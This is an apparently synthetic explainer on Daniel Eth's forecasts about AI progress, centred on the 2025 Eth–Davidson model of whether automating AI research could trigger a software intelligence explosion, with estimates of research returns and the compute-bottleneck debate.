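# Daniel Eth's Forecasts on AI Progress and an Intelligence Explosion

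## Who Daniel Eth is and what kinds of forecast Eth makes

Daniel Eth is a researcher who writes about how fast artificial intelligence will improve, and especially about what happens once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Eth formerly worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied large-scale risks and the long-term future from 2005 to 2024 (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). Most of Eth's public writing is short and appears on X as @daniel_271828, on Bluesky, and in comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites used by many people who work on AI risk.

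Eth's main piece of forecasting is a much longer paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Eth and Tom Davidson published that March with Forethought. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle a rapid transition to advanced AI. Eth returned to the subject in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy published that September. According to the reference list in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the other co-authors include Davidson and the computer scientist Jeff Clune.

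Eth's earlier work was broader. In 2021, Eth contributed to *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a series of posts from a project that tried to map the disagreements behind debates about catastrophic AI risk and turn the map into software that accepts probabilities. One of Eth's posts that year, *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, dealt with when and how machines might come to do almost all economically relevant mental work. The contributors acknowledged that the underlying model handled feedback loops badly because its causal diagram had no cycles. The 2025 report is about one such loop. In February 2023, Eth published an introductory explainer that argues in five points for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

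### Compute and software

Eth and Davidson trace AI progress to two sources, compute and software. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test new ideas. Developers get more of it by spending more money or by buying newer chips that do more per dollar. Eth and Davidson's example of progress from more compute is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It was basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2, but it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent.

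Eth and Davidson use "AI software" to mean nearly everything except the hardware. It includes the design of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the fine-tuning that turns a predictor of internet text into an assistant, and the "scaffolding", meaning the code around a model that lets it use a web browser or work in a chain with other models. They group a larger quantity of data with compute, but count techniques for finding better data as software.

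Better software can achieve the same performance with less compute, or performance that no earlier system had. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a cheaper, faster GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was a more capable system. The two kinds of improvement are hard to separate in practice, because a developer who learns to train a given model with half the compute can use the other half to train a bigger model.

In May 2025 Eth cited an estimate from Epoch, a research group that measures AI trends, that better algorithms for pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text) had contributed about half as much to progress in language models as growth in compute had. By that estimate, algorithms account for a third of progress and compute for two thirds, so progress would slow threefold if compute stopped growing. Eth labelled this a naive calculation. It assumes that software would keep improving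 at its old pace without new hardware, which some sceptics deny.

### The loop, and the trouble with chips

The idea of a loop is much older than language models. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

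Eth and Davidson set a lower threshold for starting the process, which they call ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). This is AI that can do all the work of AI research and development, and so could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. It would not need to be able to do other jobs, such as cooking or nursing. They define an intelligence explosion as a period of very fast progress that keeps accelerating and ends with AI far beyond human ability.

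In the 2026 paper, Eth and co-authors define an intelligence explosion more loosely, as a dramatic speed-up, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Suppose AI takes over the research and progress jumps to several times its old pace, but each further gain then takes longer than the last. That would not be an intelligence explosion under the 2025 definition, which requires progress to keep accelerating, but it might well be one under the 2026 definition.

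Many sceptics of an intelligence explosion accept that AI can help to improve AI, but argue that manufacturing and construction limit how fast this can happen. An AI might design a better chip in an afternoon, but manufacturing the chip and building the data centre to house it would still take years.

Eth and Davidson grant the sceptics this point, then ask whether better software alone could keep the loop going if the world's stock of AI hardware stopped growing on the day ASARA arrived. Developers can switch to a better training algorithm without building a factory, and they can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately, as Eth and co-authors note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Eth and Davidson call the result a software intelligence explosion if progress accelerates with hardware fixed, and a fizzle if each doubling of AI software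 takes longer than the one before. The outcome depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows faster than improvements become hard to find, which their model represents with a single number.

Eth and Davidson deliberately made a conservative assumption by holding hardware fixed. Companies will presumably keep buying chips, and Eth and Davidson expect this to make an intelligence explosion more likely than their analysis implies.

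A software-only loop could still be limited by hardware. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that test their ideas, so a fixed stock of chips might slow the search for better software. This objection, called the compute bottleneck, differs from the one about factories because it concerns whether software progress itself depends on growing hardware. Eth knew of it well before 2025. An older comment in *All of Daniel_Eth's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's archive of Eth's posts there, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that decent ideas for algorithms may always be plentiful, but that most can't be explored until hardware improves. In the 2021 model, whether software progress depends on hardware was also an open question that affected when advanced AI would arrive.

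Whether software alone could drive an intelligence explosion matters for regulation. Most proposals for governing AI focus on hardware. Governments would track who owns the chips, or require safety tests for any system trained with more than a set amount of compute. Forethought's report concludes that if better software can multiply what the same chips achieve, those measures will quickly become outdated for the leading developers, and regulators will also have to monitor research inside the companies.

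### What would count as being right

Eth makes conditional forecasts and trend forecasts, and criticises other people's probabilities. These differ in how and when evidence bears on them, so they are worth separating.

The main claim of the 2025 report is conditional. Eth and Davidson think a software intelligence explosion would be "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant once ASARA was created and human social factors did not prevent the explosion. Nobody can score this forecast until ASARA exists. In September 2026, Eth and co-authors were still asking what would happen if efforts to automate AI research succeed.

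Even then, a failure of the forecast will be easier to judge than a success, because the condition that hardware stays fixed will probably never hold. If ASARA arrives and companies keep adding chips, but progress still fails to accelerate, that would count heavily against the forecast, since the loop would have had more hardware than Eth and Davidson assumed. If progress does accelerate, somebody will have to work out how much of the acceleration came from software and how much from the new chips, which may be hard to do from outside the companies. If governments slow everything down, the forecast will go untested.

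The wording also makes the forecast hard to test. Eth wrote on Bluesky the day after publication that "this one could go either way". Either outcome is consistent with a forecast near even odds, so a single case will reveal little about how good the forecast was. Eth added in the same thread that if there is a software intelligence explosion, it could produce radically superhuman AI within months of nearly full automation. That forecast at least has a rough time limit, though "could" weakens it.

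In the meantime, people can check the reasoning behind the forecast. Human researchers are already improving AI software, so their record gives some indication of how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Such evidence can make the forecast more or less believable, but it cannot show that the forecast came true.

A trend forecast can be checked without such a wait, because each new model supplies a data point. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to much disappointment. On 9 August, Eth wrote that the model had not lived up to OpenAI's hype but was "*exactly* in line with extrapolations from prior AI advancements". Eth added that readers should expect the fast progress of recent years to continue.

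That post contains a claim about the past and a claim about the future. Anyone could check the first that same week by fitting a curve to some measure of AI ability for the models before GPT-5 and seeing whether GPT-5 landed on it. Checking the second requires extending the curve and waiting. The choice of measure matters a lot. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a set success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Another is benchmark scores, which can flatten simply because models run out of questions to get wrong. Eth names no measure in the 9 August post. A post from the day before compares GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and calls the step an incremental improvement along "the same exponential trend". A scorer can use that description because on an exponential trend, ability multiplies by the same factor in each equal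 stretch of time.

If later models are well above the extended curve, a fair score would reflect both that fast progress continued, as Eth said to expect, and that the old trend was a poor guide to how fast.

Criticism of someone else's probabilities can be checked without new data. In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential report on when transformative AI might arrive (roughly, AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution), published *two year update on my personal ai timelines*. Cotra now put the chance of transformative AI at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Daniel_Eth replied with graphs of the probability these numbers implied for each year, spreading it evenly within each range for simplicity.

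Two features of the graphs bothered Eth most. The first was a dip in the yearly chance between 2026 and 2030, which Eth said "seems unjustified to me". Eth suggested putting 5% on arrival by 2026, which would remove the dip. That would leave 10 percentage points for the next four years, or 2.5 points a year, compared with less than 1.5 a year before 2026. The yearly chance would then keep rising, to a little over 3 points from 2030 to 2036 and almost 4 from 2036 to 2040, before falling to 1 point in the 2040s. The second feature was this fall, which Eth thought was too steep but easier to defend than the dip.

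The other feature was a conditional probability that Cotra had not stated but that followed from the stated figures. If there is a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036, there is a 65% chance of reaching 2036 without it. Cotra gave the four years after that another 15 points. So, for someone who has reached 2036 and seen no transformative AI, the chance of its arriving by 2040 is

(50% − 35%) / (100% − 35%) = 15/65 ≈ 23%.

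Eth found this 23% "quite high from where we're now standing". The division is correct, and the figures break no rule of probability. Eth's objection is that they fit badly with what a reasonable person should believe about the late 2030s, which arithmetic alone cannot settle. The comment is also weak evidence of Eth's own timeline, because Eth suggested the 5% as a correction to Cotra's curve and did not draw a separate one.

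## How the 2025 report models AI that improves its own software

Eth and Davidson's model starts with a jump in research labour when ASARA arrives, then follows the loop from one doubling of software to the next. The jump sets the starting speed of progress but does not affect whether progress then accelerates.

### The jump in research labour

Training an AI system takes far more compute than running one copy of it. A language model is trained on trillions of words, while a single copy produces about ten words a second. When training ends, the same chips can therefore run many copies at once. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips used to train a leading system of early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They expected this number to reach many millions within a few years, because it rises as systems get larger.

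Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people already do some kind of AI software research, but most do not work on the most advanced systems. Davidson, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, suggests that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the double digits.

Other estimates of the number of copies are similar. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates about 7 million by dividing the amount of text that AIs process in a day by the amount a human worker processes, though this counts only tasks that AI can already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* forecasts that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. The capacity to run AI agents has also grown by 4.6 times in a year, while compute has grown by 2.6 times, according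 to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026.

However, a million copies might not do the work of a million researchers. Eth and Davidson warn that the first ASARA systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million of them would do only as much as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson still expect AI to contribute orders of magnitude more research labour than humans do soon after ASARA, since better software would keep making the systems cheaper to run. They also point out that an AI good enough for the hardest research tasks would probably be much better than humans at many of the others. And once AI can do 95% of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would then get 20 times as much human effort as before.

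Eth and Davidson guess that all this labour would cut the efficiency doubling time from about six months to a month or two. Progress would be three to six times faster, with a workforce that may be hundreds of times larger.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how much ASARA would speed up software progress. They defined ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much labour. In one of their calculations, 30 times as many researchers speed up progress only 2.8 times, because people working in parallel get in each other's way and experiments also need compute. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies this by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker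 AI will already have found some of the easy improvements by the time ASARA arrives. The range is mostly judgement, and anyone who doubts it can change the starting speed without changing the rest of the model.

### A toy model with papers

To show how the loop could either keep accelerating or die out, Eth and Davidson imagine a fixed stock of chips that can at first run just one AI researcher. The AI writes one paper a month, and every paper is an equal step forward. No AI becomes more productive, but the papers reduce the computing power each AI needs, so the same chips can run more of them. When efficiency doubles, so does the number of researchers.

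Suppose the first doubling takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18. One AI writes the first 2 papers in 2 months. Two AIs then need 3 months to write 6, and four AIs need 4.5 months to write 18. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, which is a fizzle. Ten doublings, which would make the software about a thousand times as efficient, would take nearly 19 years.

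Now suppose that each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Improvements are still getting harder to find, but more slowly than the workforce grows. The first doubling takes 2 months as before, the second needs 3 papers from two AIs and takes 1.5 months, and the third needs 4.5 papers from four AIs and takes 1.125 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the times add up to a finite total:

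2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

Taken literally, this means infinitely many doublings before the end of the eighth month, though Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to prevent that. But the thousandfold improvement that took 19 years in the fizzle takes about seven and a half months here.

If each step needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, twice as many AIs finish it in the same 2 months, and efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. Steps get faster if the work less than doubles each time and slower if it more than doubles.

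Human population once followed the accelerating pattern. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists its doublings, starting from about 200 million people in the year 0. The doublings took 1,100 years, then 660, 140, 60 and 40. More people could farm more land and come up with better ways of farming, which fed still more people. The pattern has since ended, and the population has grown by only about a third since 2000.

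### Returns to software research

Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson replace papers with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work ever done on the problem). If r is 2, doubling that effort makes software four times as good.

Software counts as twice as good when the same chips can run twice as many copies of the same AI, or when the AI has become more capable in a way that helps research by the same amount. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that this measure is less clear before ASARA exists, which complicates any measurement of r made today, since it comes from that period.

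The speed of the loop follows from the definition. Write S for the level of software and W for cumulative effort. Then S is proportional to W^r, and to double S, researchers must multiply W by 2^(1/r). The work that goes into one doubling is the difference between W at its end and W at its start. Since W grows by the same factor every time, so does this difference, and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are there to do it. So each doubling takes

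2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This is exactly 1 when r = 1, more than 1 when r is smaller and less than 1 when r is larger. In these terms, the toy fizzle has an r of about 0.63 and the toy explosion an r of about 1.7.

Eth and Davidson work through two cases, in both of which the first doubling takes one month. They chose a month mainly for illustration. It is at the short end of their earlier guess because they now count gains in capability, as well as efficiency, as software progress.

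| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |

With r = 0.7, five doublings take about 300 days. With r = 3, they take about 73 days, and the infinite series of doublings would take a little over 80 days.

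Eth and Davidson think that people could hold progress near r = 1, although it would be a strange coincidence if r were exactly 1 without intervention. During the COVID pandemic, many countries tightened restrictions when cases rose and relaxed them when cases fell, which kept the number of people each patient infected close to 1 for long periods. Governments might similarly slow AI down when progress feels too fast and remove barriers when it feels too slow.

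The calculation assumes that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one researcher working for ten months. Ten researchers usually achieve less, because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. Eth and Davidson say that accounting for this would bring every path closer to steady exponential growth. They expect the problem to be smaller for AI researchers, which could share databases in a way that people cannot share memories.

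Davidson and Houlden add the correction to the formula, so that each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel labour doubles. The 2025 report's rule is the same formula with p = 1. Davidson and Houlden's median guess for p is 0.3, which also allows for the share of progress that depends on compute for experiments.

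The correction makes a big difference to the speed. With p = 0.3 and r = 3, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, compared with 37% less under the original rule, and the infinite series takes nearly eight months. With the same p and r = 0.7, each doubling takes only 9% longer than the last. The dividing line stays at r = 1, so the correction does not change which cases count as explosions, but an explosion just above the line could be hard to tell from steady growth for a long time. Davidson's median numbers in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* imply that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The medians in his later paper with Houlden, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, imply that it must double about twenty times.

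### Why a fizzle could still bring a fast year

Five doublings make software 32 times as good. In the r = 0.7 case, this happens in a bit under a year with no new chips.

Eth and Davidson compare this with progress in the early 2020s. They guess that, counting gains in capability, software was doubling about four times a year, a 16-fold improvement, while the compute used to train the largest systems grew about fourfold. Multiplied together, these give 64-fold a year. By this comparison, which they call incredibly rough, progress in the first year of a fizzle would be in the same range as a normal recent year of hardware and software progress combined, but the fizzle would begin with ASARA already in place.

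This pace would not last, as continuing the r = 0.7 series gives only about two doublings in the second year. Even a much more extreme fizzle, with a first doubling of three days and r = 0.9, would slow down. It would produce about 30 doublings in its first year, or five years of progress at the recent rate, but only about a year and a half's worth in its second.

If people tried to pause AI by freezing the supply of chips once ASARA arrives, progress could continue at about the old pace for another year, even if Eth and Davidson are wrong about an explosion.

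### How far software could go

Eth and Davidson give two reasons why r cannot stay above 1 forever. Signals take time to cross a chip, so software cannot improve faster than the hardware can put the changes into effect. And a fixed set of chips can run only a finite, though enormous, number of algorithms, so one of them must be the best. Once that algorithm was found, r would be 0, because further research would not help. Progress would stop accelerating earlier, when r fell below 1, and the full path would be an S-curve.

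How long the acceleration lasts depends on the starting value of r and the distance to the limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches 0 at the limit. A loop that starts at r = 3 would then accelerate for two thirds of the available doublings, while one that starts at r = 1.2 would accelerate for only a sixth of them. If r starts just above 1, the explosion might therefore be modest even if the limit is very distant.

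Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limit lies just above the first ASARA systems. Humans are probably only the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. People also differ widely in ability, and humanity still gains from larger populations and more specialisation.

Eth and Davidson's numerical argument compares AI training with human learning. Estimates of the brain's computing power are typically around 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs about 10^24 operations by age thirty. By early 2025, developers were using close to 10^26 operations to train the largest AI systems, and Eth and Davidson expect ASARA to take substantially more. If a brain can learn to do research with so much less computation, better training software should be able to close much of the gap.

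Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) turns this into an estimate. It starts with a future system trained with 10^29 operations, five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than human learning uses. It adds four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, which gives a midpoint of about 12 in total. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 6 to 16.

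The comparison with the brain depends on rough estimates of what the brain computes, but it is at least based on something that exists. The orders of magnitude beyond the brain are much more speculative. Davidson and Houlden estimate them by multiplying guesses, such as a 3- to 300-fold gain from better-quality training data and a 3- to 30-fold gain from better learning algorithms. The product was between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, and they cut the top to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. They acknowledge that the total would be far larger than any improvement on record, and the largest example they cite is a gain of two orders of magnitude over three years.

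Eth and Davidson think a software intelligence explosion is more likely if ASARA comes soon, because researchers will have used up fewer of the available improvements and r will have had less time to fall.

### Why this formula

The model depends on the assumption that each doubling of effort brings a fixed number of doublings in software. Eth and Davidson defend this assumption in an appendix, arguing that researchers tend to find the easy ideas first and that a good idea usually improves software by a proportion, such as halving the compute needed, whatever the starting level. If a field also contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over many orders of magnitude, then each doubling of effort solves roughly the same number of new problems and each solution multiplies performance by a similar factor, which together give the relationship that r describes.

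Economists use much the same relationship. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to AI:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is the research effort at a given moment and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and r is λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, and A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). That rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or r is above 1. Eth and Davidson's rule is the version with λ = 1. Epoch AI cautions that this treats research labour as the only input and will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter a lot.

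Models of this kind, called semi-endogenous growth models, are popular because they explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially. If ideas get harder to find, it takes ever more researchers to keep growth steady.

Eth and Davidson also cite experience curves, in which a product's cost tends to fall by a fixed proportion each time the total number made doubles. The pattern appears in aerospace, shipbuilding and construction, and has held for decades in transistors and solar panels. But experience curves relate cost to production, and economists usually attribute them to workers getting better at their jobs. They are evidence that steady proportional gains are common in technology, but not that AI software research produces them.

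The most direct evidence for the formula is that AI efficiency and the number of AI researchers have both grown roughly exponentially. But two steady growth rates give only one ratio, and other formulas can produce the same ratio over a limited period. Eth and Davidson concede that most of their support is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake here "could turn the analysis in this piece on its head". For example, if each doubling of effort added a fixed amount to software's level instead of multiplying it, the loop would eventually fizzle out, however large that amount was.

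## Whether measured returns are high enough, and what could slow the loop

Until ASARA exists, estimates of r must come from the record of human research, and both software progress and cumulative effort are hard to measure. Epoch AI points out that frequent data on software research are rare.

### What the historical data give

In the Forethought report, Eth and Davidson rely most on a study of image recognition by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho for Epoch AI. The compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. To measure research effort, the Epoch team counted the people who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Their median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The Epoch team also studied four other fields, and Eth and Davidson added a rough figure for algorithms of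 all kinds.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Covers the cost of training a system, not of running it |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Measures savings in data, not in compute |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs do not use deep learning |
| Satisfiability solvers (can a set of logical conditions all hold?) | 3.5 | Mostly not deep learning |
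| Linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) | 1.1 | Mostly not deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Very rough measure of research effort |

The last figure comes from dividing the growth rate of algorithmic progress by that of the workforce. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Most programmers do not research algorithms, and Eth and Davidson advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

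Even the image recognition figure depends on how one measures progress. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, rather than every nine. With the same count of researchers, that would lower the estimate from 1.4 to about 0.8, which is low enough for the loop to fizzle out.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements that the data on training don't cover. Fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. They find some support for this in an informal estimate by Anthropic that such techniques were equivalent to tripling training compute each year, about the same as better training algorithms. New capabilities might add another factor of two. Their best guess for r is then between 1 and 4, still below Davidson's earlier estimates for hardware, which were about 7 over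 the long run and 5 for graphics chips.

All those figures come from a period when researchers had more compute for experiments every year. For a world with fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson cut the range to between 0.5 and 2. The starting values are measurements of a sort, but the adjustments are mostly judgement. The final range is also centred, in ratio terms, on the dividing line of 1, since 0.5 is half of 1 and 2 is twice 1.

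In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden did a similar exercise in more detail. Eth did not co-author this follow-up, which builds on the joint report.

| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition estimate | 1.4 | Epoch AI's data |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting | 4 | Judgement |
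| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| No larger hardware scales to explore | 1.7 | Ratio of the nine-month and 16-month figures |
| Returns worsen before 2030 | 1.2 | Assumed distance to the limits of software |

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it starts above 1. The most disputed step is the cut for experiments, which is a half in the 2025 report but only a quarter here.

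### The compute bottleneck

A million AI researchers sharing one stock of chips would each have very little compute for experiments, which could slow the loop. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for finished systems, and that researchers can often learn from small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. They add that with so much labour available, AI systems could design each experiment more carefully and drop unpromising ones early.

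Economists would ask how easily labour can substitute for compute. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however much labour is available. In the standard formula, if the two inputs start with equal weight, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most

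2^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a mild compute bottleneck, equivalent to a σ of about 0.83. With that bottleneck, even an unlimited supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. That would be a very large jump, but the loop could not keep accelerating beyond that point.

Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the 1.4 estimate, raised this problem on X within days of the report's publication. Besiroglu observed that software has improved at about the same rate as hardware has grown, before and during the deep learning era and in other kinds of software too. This would be a strange coincidence if software progress did not need hardware. The match isn't decisive evidence, because investment and the number of researchers rose over the same years and could have driven both trends.

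In the same discussion, Natalia Coelho pointed out that an economics paper's range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ implied that labour and capital are complements. By the formula above, the low end allows less than a doubling of research effort and the high end about a hundredfold increase. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a baseline of 0.61, which caps the increase at about threefold. But these values draw on estimates for the whole economy, and AI research may be quite different. The ratio of compute to researchers in AI has changed by orders of magnitude without progress stalling, which is some evidence against a very low σ.

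Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ directly, using data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies bought much more compute per researcher. This gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

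Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can afford, and their price rose faster than wages because the largest runs kept growing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed human workforce could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

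The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu, lacking better information, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. A different but constant ratio would affect the results little, but if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance.

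The second model also weakens two of Eth and Davidson's replies. An algorithm that halves the compute that experiments need also lets the company train a better frontier system, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Extrapolating from runs a thousandth of the size would allow a thousand times as many experiments, but this would be a one-time gain. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation to keep the loop accelerating.

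Davidson and Houlden counter that if near-frontier experiments are what matter, past growth in compute did not allow more of them, because each one also came to need more compute. Software improved anyway, so freezing the stock of chips might slow software progress less than it seems.

### A calculation that comes out just below one

Ho and Whitfill made two kinds of estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by Epoch AI. When they used the number of published papers as the measure of research effort, their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above 1. They then tried data from OpenAI instead, where effort depends on both staff and compute. In continuously compounded annual rates, software efficiency grew at 1.1 (a tripling each year), compute spending at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They guessed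 that compute accounts for about 0.67 of research effort, from its share of research spending. This gives

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

With compute fixed, only labour, which supplies a third of the effort, can grow, so the relevant figure is about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill say that the same cut would put all their estimates below 1, including those based on papers. This calculation assumes that σ is exactly 1, which is a milder bottleneck than the complements case. In Davidson and Houlden's table, a two-thirds cut at the experiments step would lower r from 4 to 1.3, and the next step would lower it to 0.75.

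Ho and Whitfill don't trust these numbers much, and their reasons apply to every estimate of r so far. Language models have borrowed ideas from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort. Counting OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out academic research. Since academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies, including it would raise r. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and had to assume that progress was steady.

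They also doubt the formula itself. Economists developed it for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would quickly multiply research labour by orders of magnitude. The formula puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many of them would finish everything at once. It also treats progress as a growing number of AIs, whereas most people picture AIs getting smarter. Nobody knows how many extra researchers would match a given gain in intelligence.

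Ho and Whitfill would like to see experiments that test the compute bottleneck directly, for example by giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes. The results might not apply at the largest scales, which only a few companies can afford to study.

### Estimates from 2026

New estimates of r in 2026 have mostly reused old data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Eth and co-authors cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, a range that covers the three estimates based on papers but not the lower one based on OpenAI's inputs. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They treat compute as a separate problem and accept that a software-driven explosion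 looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They describe the evidence on whether experiments must grow this way as mixed.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the current loop, in which AI does only part of the research, is already strong enough to sustain itself. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Based on how quickly better algorithms raise that score, they calculate that each extra point must increase research effort by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself.

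Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual increase in productivity is 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points, and the 16th root of 4 is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing. Their result concerns partial automation, so it doesn't show what would happen after ASARA.

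The threshold is sensitive to the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate by Ho, from February 2026, that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from their 9% to about 7%. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

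Faster software progress may also depend more on hardware than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 times at small ones. Some innovations help only in large models, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually be unable to train models large enough to benefit from them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that earlier studies underestimated software progress but also neglected this dependence on scale, and that the net effect on the chance of an explosion is unclear.

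### Retraining time

Training each new system also takes time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, so software could hardly double every few days if each improvement required a new run.

Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can use some of their software gains to shorten training. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a system, the same chips can train it in half the time. Developers can also improve a trained model without retraining it from scratch, by fine-tuning it or building better scaffolding.

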